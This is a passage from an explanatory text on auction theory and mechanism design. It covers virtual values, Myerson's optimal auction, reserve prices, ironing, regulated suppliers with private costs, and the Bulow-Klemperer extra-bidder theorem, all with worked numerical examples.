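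If the buyer could overstate his value but not understate it, the seller would achieve the first best and leave no rent, as Krähmer and Strausz point out. In the two-type example, the seller could offer quality 3 at 9 and quality 4 at 16, and the high type would have to buy the item meant for him. The low type could claim to be a high type, but he would lose 4. So the seller has to leave a rent only because the buyer can pass for a lower type.

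When outside options differ between types, ruling out even the less important lie can help the seller. In the earlier example where the high type could get a surplus of 4.5 elsewhere, the seller raised the quality of his item from 4 to 4.5 so that the low type wouldn't want it. If the low type cannot pose as a high type, the seller can sell the high type the efficient quality 4 for 11.5 and earn 3.5 instead of 3.375. Krähmer and Strausz find the same effect in a model with a continuum of types, where the upward distortion disappears and the principal always does strictly better.

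### When higher types do not always want more

In an auction for one object, a buyer with a higher value always gains more from an increase in his chance of winning. With other goods, single crossing can fail. Araujo, Parra and Vieira (2026), in *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing*, study a monopolist whose customers differ in expertise θ, which ranges from 0.1 to 1. Quality q is worth

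θ(q²/2 − q/2) + θ + q

to a customer, so experts gain more than novices from an improvement when quality is above ½, and less when it is below ½.

The rent formula still holds. A customer's rent grows with θ at the rate 1 − q(1 − q)/2, which is how fast the value of quality q rises with expertise. But the simple test for honesty fails. Where quality is below ½, more expert customers value an increase in quality less, so a menu that keeps customers honest cannot give them more of it. Elsewhere, a menu in which quality rises with expertise may discourage small lies but not large ones, so the seller has to check each type against distant types as well as neighboring ones.

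The best menu offers nothing between quality 0.376 and quality 0.624. Customers with θ below about 0.397 get quality 0.376, those between 0.397 and 0.533 get quality 0.624, and quality rises smoothly after that. Around quality ½, all customers value an improvement almost equally, so skipping this region barely affects rents, but it moves many customers closer to the quality the seller would like to give them. The two levels add up to 1, which makes the rent grow at the same rate at both, so every customer is indifferent between the two items, whatever his expertise. Araujo and colleagues prove that no other menu does better, including menus that offer lotteries.

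They also solve a procurement problem in which larger suppliers have more overhead but cope better with congestion. A larger supplier has a higher marginal cost at low output but a lower one at high output. The buyer's best contract orders the same quantity from all the smaller suppliers and more from the larger ones. Every supplier produces more than the efficient quantity, including the largest, so "no distortion at the top" fails. The largest supplier is also indifferent between his own contract and the one for the smallest, which single crossing would rule out. Supplier size runs from 0.25 to 0.5 in the model. The rent peaks at a size of about 0.486 and then falls very slightly, because beyond that point the extra overhead outweighs the advantages of being larger.

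## Virtual values and the optimal auction

The rent formula gives the surplus of each type, but the seller doesn't know which type she faces, so she cares about the average surplus across types. With that average, we can write her expected revenue in terms of who gets the object, without referring to payments.

### The average rent

Let b be the buyer's highest possible value. Averaging the rent formula over all types gives

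E[U(v)] = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ [∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds] f(v) dv.

The double integral takes each type v in turn and adds up Q(s) over all the types s below him. We can add up the same terms in the other order, by taking each s in turn and looking at the types above it. Q(s) enters the rent of every type above s, and those types have total probability 1 − F(s). So

E[U(v)] = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ Q(s)(1 − F(s)) ds.

Multiplying and dividing by f(s) turns the integral back into an average over types:

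E[U(v)] = U(a) + E[Q(v)(1 − F(v))/f(v)].

What a buyer pays on average is what he receives on average, E[vQ(v)], less his average rent:

E[P(v)] = E[Q(v)φ(v)] − U(a), where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The quantity φ(v) is the buyer's virtual value. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson’s Optimal Auction Design* (2025) derive the same result line by line from the payment formula. The seller gains nothing by leaving the lowest type a surplus, so she sets U(a) = 0. Her total expected revenue is then the expected virtual value of whoever gets the object, counting zero when nobody does. This holds for any selling procedure that leaves the lowest types no surplus, even one that allocates the object badly.

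We can check this with Vickrey's two bidders, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. For them, (1 − F(v))/f(v) is 100 − v, so φ(v) = 2v − 100. The higher of the two values averages 66⅔, so the winner's virtual value averages 33⅓, which is the revenue we found for all three auctions in the last section.

### Why the virtual value is below the value

*Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design* (Quint, 2023) describes the fraction (1 − F(v))/f(v) as the ratio of "higher valuations" to "this valuation". The numerator is the probability that the buyer has a value above v, and so gains rent when the seller serves type v. The denominator measures how likely the buyer is to be type v.

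In the last section's example, giving types between 30 and 31 an extra 0.1 chance of getting the object raised the rent of every type above 31 by 0.1. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, types in that range have probability 0.01 and an average value of 30.5, so the change adds 0.0305 to expected surplus. But 69 percent of types are above 31, and types inside the range also gain 0.05 on average, so expected rents rise by 0.0695 and the seller loses 0.039. The virtual value at 30.5 is −39, and −39 × 0.01 × 0.1 gives the same loss.

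At the top of the range there are no higher types, so the virtual value equals the value, which is "no distortion at the top" again. The two-type menu follows the same pattern. The low type's virtual value per unit of quality was 3 − 1 = 2, so the seller stopped at quality 2, where the next unit cost her 2.

Quint also notes that a buyer's virtual value, averaged over all his types, equals his lowest possible value a. This is because a seller who always gives him the object can't charge more than a.

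### Virtual value as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts recognized the virtual value as marginal revenue, a basic concept in monopoly theory. If 100 customers have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, a shop that charges 61 sells to 40 of them and takes in 2,440. To sell to one more customer, it must cut the price to 60, and it then takes in 2,460. The new customer pays 60, but the shop loses 1 on each of the 40 who would have bought anyway, so its marginal revenue is 20. This equals the new customer's virtual value, 2 × 60 − 100.

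By the same argument, the seller in general has to cut the price p further to reach one more customer when the density of customers f(p) is lower, so the cut is proportional to 1/f(p). Everyone with a value above p, a share 1 − F(p) of customers, also gets the cut. After subtracting that loss, the new customer adds p − (1 − F(p))/f(p) to her revenue.

In this reading each bidder is a separate market, with a demand curve showing how likely he is to buy at each price. A monopolist with limited stock and several markets sends each unit where its marginal revenue is highest, and leaves stock unsold if marginal revenue is negative in all of them. The seller in an auction does the same with one object. Bulow and Roberts show that the two problems are almost identical mathematically and need matching assumptions. Both assume, for example, that buyers can't resell and that the seller can commit to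 not offering a lower price if nobody buys.

The parallel also explains why a buyer can end up worse off when his own demand rises, because a monopolist may respond to higher demand by raising the price and selling less. This happened in the two-type menu, where the high type's rent fell to zero once his value for a unit of quality reached 6.

### The optimal auction

A distribution is regular if its virtual value rises with the value. Myerson proved that when every buyer's distribution is regular, the following rules earn the seller as much as any selling procedure can:

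- Each buyer reports his value, and the seller converts the report into a virtual value using that buyer's own distribution.
- The buyer with the highest virtual value gets the object, unless it is lower than the seller's own value for the object, in which case she keeps it.
- The winner pays the lowest value he could have reported and still won. Everyone else pays nothing.

Expected revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, so no procedure can earn more than one that picks the buyer with the highest virtual value for every combination of reports. If the seller values the object at v₀, she gives up v₀ whenever she sells, so she should sell only if the winner's virtual value exceeds v₀.

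By Myerson's lemma, buyers will report honestly only if a buyer's chance of winning never falls as his value rises. Regularity guarantees this, because a higher report means a higher virtual value and so never turns a win into a loss. The rent formula then determines the payments. Given his rivals' reports, a buyer wins if his report is above some threshold z and loses if it is below. As with a posted price, a winner with value v earns a rent of v − z, so he pays z.

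A buyer can also see directly that honesty is his best strategy whatever the others do, as in Vickrey's second-price auction. His report affects whether he buys at the price z, but not z itself. Exaggerating could only make him buy at a price above his value, and understating could only make him miss a purchase he wanted. Myerson required only that honesty be best when the others are honest too, so a seller loses no revenue by insisting on Hurwicz's stricter condition that it be best whatever they do.

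The rules extend to several identical objects. If the seller has k of them and each buyer wants one, she sells to the k buyers with the highest virtual values, as long as these are above her own value. She again charges each winner the lowest value that would have won.

### The reserve price

If all the buyers' values come from the same regular distribution, the buyer with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price r, where

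φ(r) = v₀.

In Myerson's 0-to-100 example, where v₀ = 0, the reserve price r solves 2r − 100 = 0, so it is 50. A single buyer accepts that price half the time, which gives the expected revenue of 25 mentioned at the start. A seller who valued the object at 20 would set 2r − 100 = 20 and charge at least 60. She asks for more than her own value because selling to lower types at a lower price would leave more rent to the higher types.

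With two bidders, the reserve of 50 raises expected revenue from 33⅓ to 41⅔. We can trace the gain case by case:

| The two values | Probability | Average price without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50 | ¼ | 16⅔ | 0 |
| One below, one above | ½ | 25 | 50 |
| Both above 50 | ¼ | 66⅔ | 66⅔ |

The seller loses an average of 4⅙ from the first case and gains 12½ from the second.

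With n bidders, the chance that the object goes unsold is (½)ⁿ, but the best reserve price is still 50 because the condition φ(r) = v₀ doesn't depend on n. The reserve affects the outcome only when all of a bidder's rivals have values below it, and the seller then faces that bidder as if he were the only buyer.

The seller can also use a pay-your-bid auction with the same reserve, which by revenue equivalence earns the same amount on average. Bulow and Roberts give the example of a bidder with value 80 and one rival. In the second-price auction, he pays 50 with probability 0.5 and an average of 65 with probability 0.3, so his expected payment is 44.5. In the pay-your-bid auction, he bids 55.625 and wins with probability 0.8, so his expected payment is also 44.5. His expected rent is 19.5 in both, compared with 32 without a reserve.

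Virtual values also help when the seller has to spend money to find buyers. Without private information, she should stop searching once the best value found so far exceeds a cut-off, at which the expected gain from one more search equals its cost. Quint explains that Crémer, Spiegel and Zheng solved the problem with private information by using virtual values in place of values. Suppose each search costs 1 and turns up a new buyer from the 0-to-100 example. If the seller could see values, she would stop at the first buyer with a value above about 86. Since she can't, she continues until she finds one above 90. She would also pay only up to 25 to find a first buyer, although finding him creates a surplus of 50 on average if he always gets the object.

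### Favoring the weaker bidder

When buyers' values come from different distributions, the highest value and the highest virtual value may belong to different people. Bulow and Roberts take two bidders. A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and B's anything from 10 to 30, so

φ_A = 2v_A − 10 and φ_B = 2v_B − 30.

In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays the price at which A drops out, which averages 5. A minimum bid of 10 raises revenue to 10, since B always pays it. With a minimum bid of 15, the object sells only three-quarters of the time, but average revenue rises to 11.25.

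The optimal auction gives each bidder his own reserve price, 5 for A and 15 for B. If both values are above their reserves, B wins only if his value exceeds A's by more than 10. If A reports 8 and B reports 17, their virtual values are 6 and 4, so A gets the object even though B values it at more than twice as much. A pays 7, because a report of 7 would have given him a virtual value of 4, the same as B's. Expected revenue is about 12.08.

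The seller gives up a surplus of 9 in this instance in exchange for a higher price from B at other times. If A reports 8, B must pay 18 to win, compared with 8 in the ascending auction. Myerson explains that this bias against strong bidders discourages them from understating high values. When values are uniformly distributed, each bidder's virtual value is 2v minus that bidder's highest possible value, so the stronger bidder's handicap is half the difference between the two upper limits, here (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

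This auction fails if the bidders can trade afterwards. A has just paid 7 for an object that he values at 8 and B values at 17, so both would gain if A sold it to B. B would take this possible resale into account when bidding.

Quint remarks that nobody uses the optimal auction for unequal bidders in practice. But an ordinary pay-your-bid auction also favors the weak bidder, because a strong bidder shades his bid more, so the weak bidder sometimes wins with the lower value. Neither this format nor the second-price auction always earns more. The pay-your-bid auction earns more if the weak bidder has the higher virtual value, on average, in the cases where the two formats pick different winners.

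### Ironing

So far we have assumed that virtual values rise with values. When they don't, the seller would like to give a lower type a better chance of winning than a higher one, but no payments can make buyers report their values truthfully under such a rule.

Suppose that each bidder's value is 4, 5 or 10, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and that the object is worthless to the seller. With separate values, the virtual value is the value less the gap to the next one up, multiplied by the probability of a higher type and divided by the probability of this type:

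- φ(4) = 4 − 1 × (½)/(½) = 3
- φ(5) = 5 − 5 × (¼)/(¼) = 0
- φ(10) = 10

The seller makes no net gain from selling to a buyer with value 5. If she raises his chance of winning, she can collect 5 times the increase from him, but she must leave the same amount to a buyer with value 10, who is equally likely. She would rather sell to a buyer with value 4, but she can't give that buyer a better chance of winning than a buyer with value 5.

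The best she can do is to treat the two types alike. She replaces their virtual values with the average, weighted by how common each type is:

(½ × 3 + ¼ × 0)/(¾) = 2.

This averaging is called ironing, and comparing the two types' contribution to revenue before and after it shows why it gives the right answer. With the original virtual values, the contribution is ½ × 3 × Q(4) = 1.5Q(4). With the ironed ones, it is ½ × 2 × Q(4) + ¼ × 2 × Q(5) = Q(4) + 0.5Q(5). Buyers report honestly only if Q(5) is at least Q(4), so the second amount is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal when Q(4) = Q(5). The ironed values therefore set an upper limit on revenue, which the seller reaches by treating the two types alike. Myerson's general proof uses a similar argument.

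With two bidders, at least one has value 10 with probability 7/16. The seller's revenue is then

10 × 7/16 + 2 × 9/16 = 5.5.

If the seller always gave the object to the bidder with the higher value, she would earn at most 5.125. With ironing, she sometimes gives it to a bidder whose value is 4 when the other bidder's value is 5. This lowers expected welfare by 0.125, but it lowers the bidders' expected rents by 0.5.

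If neither bidder reports a value of 10, the seller tosses a coin and the winner pays 4. If both report 10, she tosses a coin and the winner pays 10. If only one reports 10, he wins and pays 7. If the object is worth 10 to him, he gains 3, the same as he would gain on average by reporting a lower value and taking an even chance of buying at 4.

*Ironing in the Dark* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2015) describes the general ironing procedure using a plot of the revenue from a single buyer against the probability of a sale. In the example, a price of 10 sells with probability ¼ and earns 2.5, a price of 5 sells with probability ½ and also earns 2.5, and a price of 4 always sells and earns 4. The middle point lies below the straight line joining the other two, so ironing replaces the dip with that line. The line's slope, 1.5/0.75 = 2, is the ironed virtual value.

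A seller can reach any point on that line with a lottery. Bulow and Roberts give an example with 20 units to sell. A price of 60 would clear the market and bring in 1,200. Instead, the seller offers each buyer a choice between a guaranteed unit at 65 and a one-in-three chance of buying at 55. The 15 buyers who value a unit at 70 or more take the guaranteed unit. The 15 buyers with the next-highest values enter the lottery for the remaining 5 units. A buyer who values a unit at 70 expects to gain 5 from either option. The seller earns 15 × 65 + 5 × 55 = 1,250.

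The lottery in an auction need not be fair. Bulow and Roberts point out that the seller could always break ties in favor of the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet. They credit Mussa and Rosen with the first full treatment of ironing, in 1978, and Harold Hotelling with a numerical example in 1931.

Ironing matters only when the object is scarce. With a single buyer, the seller wants to serve either the whole ironed range or none of it, so a posted price is optimal for any distribution. With several bidders whose values are drawn from the same distribution, the optimal auction is always a second-price auction with a reserve price and some ironed ranges. *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments* (2016) shows that the same reserve and ranges remain optimal for any number of bidders. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026)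 notes that the seller can ignore ironing if no ironed range reaches above the reserve price.

### What ironing is worth

Irregular distributions are common. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that mixtures of different groups of buyers tend to be irregular, even when each group's values are spread evenly. A sale that attracts both casual buyers and dealers could easily have an irregular distribution. But a seller can't tell from irregularity alone how much she loses by running a second-price auction with the best reserve price.

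*Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (2020) contains an example in which the seller loses almost nothing by not ironing. Values run from 1 to 2, and those below 4/3 are four times as dense as those above. The virtual value rises to 7/6, drops to 2/3 when the value reaches 4/3, and then rises again. The seller should iron the values between 1.25 and 1.5, but with two bidders this adds only 0.2 percent to her revenue.

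The gain is larger when a few buyers have much higher values than the rest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider ten bidders, each of whom has value 5 with probability 1/10 and value 1 otherwise. In a second-price auction without a reserve, if only one bidder has value 5, he pays just 1. If the seller treats all reports from 1 up to, but not including, 5 as equal, he can no longer outbid the others by reporting slightly more than 1. He has to choose between a one-in-ten chance of buying at 1 and a certain purchase, for which the seller can charge him 4.6. The seller's expected revenue is then about 3.45. A reserve price of 5 would earn 3.26, so most of the improvement over the auction without a reserve is available without ironing.

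A more extreme version makes ironing almost as valuable as it can be. Suppose each of the ten bidders has value 1,000 with probability 1/10,000 and value 1 otherwise. A reserve price of 1,000 earns about 1 on average, because high-value bidders are rare. Having no reserve also earns about 1, because a lone high-value bidder pays only 1. With ironing, the seller collects 1 when every bidder has value 1, and 900.1 when exactly one has value 1,000.

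| Bidders and their values | Best second-price auction with a reserve | Optimal auction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two; between 1 and 2, mostly low | 1.185 | 1.188 | 0.2% |
| Ten; 1, or 5 with probability 1/10 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 6% |
| Two; 4, 5 or 10 | 4.56 | 5.50 | 21% |
| Ten; 1, or 1,000 with probability 1/10,000 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 90% |

Part of the gain in the last three rows comes from the gaps between possible values, which a second-price auction leaves to the bidders.

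*The Cost of Simple Pricing* (Schlom, 2025) bounds how much more the optimal auction can earn than a simpler one, across all distributions of buyers' values. The seller has m identical items, and each of n buyers wants one. In the simpler auction, the seller sets the best reserve price, and every winner pays the highest losing bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. Schlom shows that in the worst case, the optimal auction earns between 2 − m/n and (2 − m/n)κ times as much as the simpler one. κ depends on m and n, lies between 1 and about 1.6, and approaches 1 when the number of items is large.

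Chawla, Hartline, Malec and Sivan had already shown that ironing can at most double revenue. For a single object and n ≥ 2 bidders, Schlom's upper limit is no better than theirs, so we know only that the largest factor by which ironing can multiply revenue lies between 2 − 1/n and 2. Schlom conjectures that this factor is exactly 2 − m/n for m objects and n bidders. In large markets, Schlom's limit is exact and tighter than the earlier one. For example, if a concert hall has seats for half of the people who might want one, ironing can raise revenue by at most 50 percent.

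Schlom derives these limits from a simpler problem, in which a seller faces one buyer and can sell with probability at most c. The optimal mechanism then needs at most two prices, a high one for guaranteed delivery and a low one with rationing. It earns at most 2 − c times as much as the best single price. The worst case again has a tiny chance of an enormous value. If the seller knows that the highest value is at most twice the lowest, the limit at c = ½ falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

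Ironing can also reduce revenue if the seller misjudges the range. In the example with values 1 and 5, suppose she irons slightly too far and treats a report of 5 like all the others. Every bidder then has the same chance of buying at 1, and her revenue falls from 3.45 to 1. This is less than half of the 2.06 she would earn from a second-price auction with no reserve. Stopping slightly short of 5 would cost her almost nothing, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed their method for estimating the range from data to guard against going too far.

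### The mirror image: suppliers with private costs

When the private information is a supplier's cost c, the low-cost firms are the high types and earn the rents. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator who sets a monopolist's price and subsidy based on its reported cost. A low-cost firm can claim a higher cost, so the regulator has to treat each firm as if its cost were the virtual cost c + F(c)/f(c), where F(c) is the probability that a firm's cost is at most c and f(c) is the probability density at c. (The markup over c is smaller if the regulator also gives some weight to the firm's profit.) *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) shows that the virtual cost is 2c when costs are spread evenly from zero upwards. A buyer who values a job at 80 and faces one supplier with a cost between 0 and 100 should therefore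 offer 40, and a supplier with a cost of 10 keeps 30. With several suppliers, the buyer's expected payment equals the expected virtual cost of those she hires, so she should hire the ones with the lowest virtual costs. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) proves this for a buyer of several units. *Robust Procurement* (2025) keeps the markup F(c)/f(c) for a regulator who is unsure about demand, but caps the price at the highest possible cost. In *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026), a regulator who demands higher quality must either leave larger rents to low-cost firms or accept a greater risk that high-cost firms shut down.

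## How large the buyers' share is, and what competition does to it

The size of the rent that the optimal auction leaves the buyers depends on how their values are distributed. The seller earns almost all of the first-best welfare with some distributions and almost none of it with others. Many of the examples below use values between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 100 to keep the fractions simple.

### One buyer

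With a single buyer and an object that is worthless to the seller, first-best welfare is the buyer's average value. When the seller posts her best price p, this welfare splits into three parts. She collects p whenever the buyer's value is at least p. The buyer keeps any amount by which his value exceeds p, which on average equals the area under 1 − F above p. The rest is lost because the object goes unsold when his value is below p.

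If the value is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the seller charges ½. Her revenue is then ¼, the buyer's rent is ⅛ and the loss is ⅛.

An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a longer tail. The value exceeds v with probability e⁻ᵛ and the virtual value is v − 1, so the seller charges 1 and sells with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. Whatever the price, the value of a buyer who accepts it exceeds it by 1 on average, so at a price of 1 his average surplus equals what he pays. Revenue and rent are both 1/e, and the remaining 1 − 2/e of the possible surplus, about 0.26, is lost.

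In the equal-revenue distribution on 1 to H, the value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 to H. Every price in that range earns the seller exactly 1 on average, while first-best welfare is 1 + ln H. If the seller charges p, the buyer keeps ln(H/p) on average and ln p is lost, so the buyer gets ln H at a price of 1 and nothing at a price of H. Kleinberg and Yuan (2013), in *On the Ratio of Revenue to Welfare in Single-Parameter Mechanism Design*, use a version with no upper limit, in which the seller still earns at most 1 although the buyer's average value is infinite.

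The table shows each part as a percentage of first-best welfare.

| Distribution of the buyer's value | Price | Revenue | Rent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 60 to 100 | 60 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | ½ | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| Equal-revenue from 1 to 1,000 | 1 | 13 | 87 | 0 |
| Equal-revenue from 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 13 | 0 | 87 |

In the last two rows the seller is indifferent between the prices. A tiny change in the probabilities could make her strictly prefer either one, so the buyer's share can drop from 87 percent to zero.

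### How little the seller can earn

The equal-revenue distribution is the worst case for the seller, given the range of possible values. To see this, let R be the most she can earn from one buyer, whose value lies between L and H. No price p earns more than R, so the value is at least p with probability at most R/p. The average value is the area under this probability. The part below L contributes L, and the part from L to H contributes at most R ln(H/L). Since she could always sell at L, R is at least L. The average value is therefore at most R(1 + ln r), where r = H/L, and her share is at least

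1/(1 + ln r).

Abhishek and Hajek (2010), in *Efficiency Loss in Revenue Optimal Auctions*, prove the matching limit on the loss, which is at most ln r/(1 + ln r) of first-best welfare. If the highest possible value is twice the lowest, the seller's pricing can waste up to 41 percent of the welfare. If it is ten times the lowest, she can waste up to 70 percent. (They use "information rent" for the whole gap between first-best welfare and revenue, which includes this loss.)

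The loss is smaller when the buyer's value can take only a few levels. With K levels it stays below 1 − 1/K, however far apart the values are. With two levels it is at most (r − 1)/(2r − 1). In the earlier example of an object worth 3 or 4, the loss reaches this limit, 20 percent of the welfare, when the buyer has the high value with probability ¾ and the seller charges 4.

### Adding bidders

In a second-price auction without a reserve price, the winner keeps the difference between his own value and the next highest. When n bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the highest value averages n/(n + 1) and the second highest averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). The buyers' total rent therefore averages 1/(n + 1).

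The optimal auction adds a reserve price of ½. According to a formula in *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* (2025), its revenue is

(n − 1)/(n + 1) + (½)ⁿ/(n + 1),

where the first term is the revenue without a reserve. The object goes unsold when every value is below ½, which costs n/(n + 1) × (½)ⁿ⁺¹ in welfare. The bidders keep the rest.

| Bidders | Rents without a reserve | Revenue, optimal auction | Rents, optimal auction | Loss, optimal auction |
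|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.531 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.672 | 0.148 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.090 | 0.0004 |

With two bidders, the seller earns 5/12 in revenue, the bidders keep 1/6 in rents, and 1/12 is lost. Total rents in the optimal auction rise at first, because a second or third bidder makes a sale more likely. Each bidder's own rent falls, from 0.125 with one bidder to 0.083 with two and 0.057 with three. With ten bidders, the reserve price hardly matters and the seller gets 90 percent of first-best welfare.

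Competition raises the seller's share less when the distribution has a longer tail. With exponential values, the winner's lead over the runner-up averages 1, however many bidders there are. His share falls only because the winning value grows, and with ten bidders he still keeps 34 percent of the welfare in an auction without a reserve. If values follow a Pareto distribution in which the value exceeds v with probability 1/v² for every v above 1, the virtual value is exactly half the value. The optimal auction then always sells to the highest bidder, and the seller gets half of the welfare for any number of bidders.

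Kleinberg and Yuan give conditions under which the seller's share can't fall below what she could be sure of with one buyer. They call a distribution c-bounded if a buyer's average value is at most c times the most a seller could earn from him alone. The smallest such c is 2 for the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, e for the exponential and 2 for the Pareto distribution above. They call a regular distribution hyper-regular if φ(v)/v never falls as v rises. If the buyers' values are independent, their distributions are all c-bounded and hyper-regular, and the seller may drop any buyer from a group she is able to serve, then she earns at least 1/c of first-best welfare. Hyper-regularity helps because an efficient allocation favors high values, and virtual value then makes up at least as large a fraction of a high value as of a low one.

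Regularity alone is not enough for this result. Kleinberg and Yuan construct a regular distribution whose virtual value is about 22 percent of the value when the value is 1,000, but only 13 percent when it is a million. As more bidders enter, the winner tends to have a higher value and pays a smaller fraction of it, and the winner's share of the surplus tends to 100 percent.

The seller's share also depends on whether she can exclude individual buyers. Suppose she can install street lighting at no cost, for either all of 100 residents or none, and each resident's value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. First-best welfare is 50 on average, but she earns only about 2.3. No single resident's report is likely to change the outcome, so she can't charge a resident much more for reporting a high value than for reporting a low one. To earn the 2.3, she must refuse to install the lights when the values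 add up to less than 50. This wastes about 24 on average, and the residents keep about 24. With n residents, her share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kleinberg and Yuan show that no other restriction on who can be served together leaves the seller a smaller share, up to a constant factor, if no buyer's value exceeds a fixed multiple of what she could earn from him alone.

The loss from unsold objects usually shrinks faster than the rents as more bidders join. If all n bidders share a distribution whose highest value is r times its lowest, Abhishek and Hajek show that the lost fraction of welfare is at most (1 − 1/r)ⁿ. With r = 2 and ten bidders, that is less than 0.1 percent. If the distributions differ, extra bidders may not reduce the loss at all, because one bidder's values can be so much higher than the others' that the seller in effect faces him alone.

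### An extra bidder or the best reserve price

A seller can try to earn more by working out the best reserve price or by finding another bidder. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that the extra bidder is worth more. An auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve price earns at least as much, on average, as any selling procedure with n bidders. In the version for private values, the theorem assumes that

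- the bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution,
- that distribution is regular, and
- every bidder is "serious", meaning that he values the object at least as much as the seller does.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline 2026) gives René Kirkegaard's short proof that, when bidders share a regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n bidders. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value. Among procedures that always sell the object to one of the n + 1 bidders, the most profitable therefore gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, even if that is negative. Under a shared regular distribution, that bidder also has the highest value, so no procedure that always sells earns more than the second-price auction. One such procedure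 runs the optimal auction for the first n bidders and, if none of them buys, gives the object to the last bidder for free. It earns exactly the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the second-price auction must earn at least that much.

When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an auction with two bidders and no reserve price earns ⅓ on average, while the best fixed price for a single bidder, ½, earns ¼. With three bidders and no reserve, the average is ½, compared with 5/12 from the optimal auction for two. The extra bidder raises revenue on average but not in every case. When the first bidder's value is above ½, the fixed price earns ½ and the two-bidder auction averages only 11/24. When it is below ½, the fixed price earns nothing and the auction averages 5/24.

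The theorem can fail when one of its conditions does. In this example, a second bidder who may not want the object at all is worth more than the reserve price only if the probability that he wants it is at least ¾. The theorem can also fail without regularity. In the earlier example with ten bidders and a tiny chance of a value of 1,000, the optimal auction earned 1.90, while an auction with eleven bidders and no reserve would earn about 1. Brown University's *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025) gives an example in which the bidders' distributions differ. If one bidder has an enormous value and all the others have values near zero, a second-price auction earns a negligible fraction of what the optimal auction does.

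A seller with k identical objects needs k extra bidders for the same guarantee. The theorem also limits how much a reserve price can add without extra bidders. Hartline shows that a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue from the same n bidders. For two bidders with evenly spread values, it earns 80 percent of the optimum.

Bulow and Klemperer applied their result to company takeovers. In late 1993, Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, although it knew that QVC also wanted to bid. The deal gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. The boards argued that Paramount had negotiated a better price by effectively excluding other bidders. QVC sued and won in the Delaware courts. Bulow and Klemperer think the courts were right because, under their assumptions, no negotiating advantage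 is worth as much as one more serious bidder.

### Rents that pay for entry

Bulow and Klemperer don't model where the extra bidder comes from. If bidding is costly, buyers will bid only if they expect a rent, so a seller who cuts rents may lose bidders.

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, study a seller with plenty of potential bidders, each of whom must pay a fixed cost, such as the cost of inspecting the object or preparing a bid, before he learns his value. Bidders enter until the expected rent falls to the cost of entry, so on average they gain nothing and the seller's revenue equals the winner's value less everyone's entry costs. Since the seller receives all the net surplus, any welfare loss reduces her own payoff, and she should not set a reserve price above her own value for the object.

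Suppose that entry costs 1/12 and values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without a reserve price, each of three bidders expects a rent of exactly 1/12, so three enter and the seller earns ½. A reserve of ½ is best for any fixed number of bidders, but with it each of three bidders would expect only 0.057, less than the entry cost. One of them therefore stays away, the other two expect 1/12 each, and the seller earns 5/12, a sixth less than without the reserve.

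The auction without a reserve also attracts the right number of bidders. In a second-price auction, the winner's rent is the difference between his value and the next-highest value, which is also the amount his presence adds to welfare. A bidder therefore enters only if he expects to add at least as much to welfare as it costs him to enter. McAfee and McMillan prove that a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his own bid also attracts the best number of bidders for the seller.

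These results depend on how bidders decide to enter. Bulow and Klemperer note that if bidders arrive one after another, an early bidder may bid high to scare off later ones. A reserve price can then increase entry by making this tactic harder. The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* considers potential bidders who each decide at random whether to take part. In that model, the seller never does best when all of them are certain to take part, even if there are very few, so she can raise her revenue by discouraging entry somewhat.

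### Mechanisms that balance the two sides

A platform that needs both sellers and buyers to return may not want to maximize revenue. But requiring an equal split between the two sides can destroy nearly all of the surplus. With the equal-revenue distribution, no mechanism earns the seller more than 1, so under an equal split the two sides together get at most 2 out of a possible 1 + ln H.

In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) instead ask that each side get the same fraction of the most it could get from any mechanism. This condition comes from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution to bargaining problems. With one buyer whose value is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the seller can get at most ¼ and the buyer at most ½. A price of 0.2 gives them 0.16 and 0.32, which is 64 percent of the maximum for each, and preserves 96 percent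 of first-best welfare. When the object is worthless to the seller, there is always a mechanism that meets the condition and preserves at least half of first-best welfare. For some irregular distributions, no such mechanism preserves more. For regular distributions, a single price can preserve at least 85 percent.

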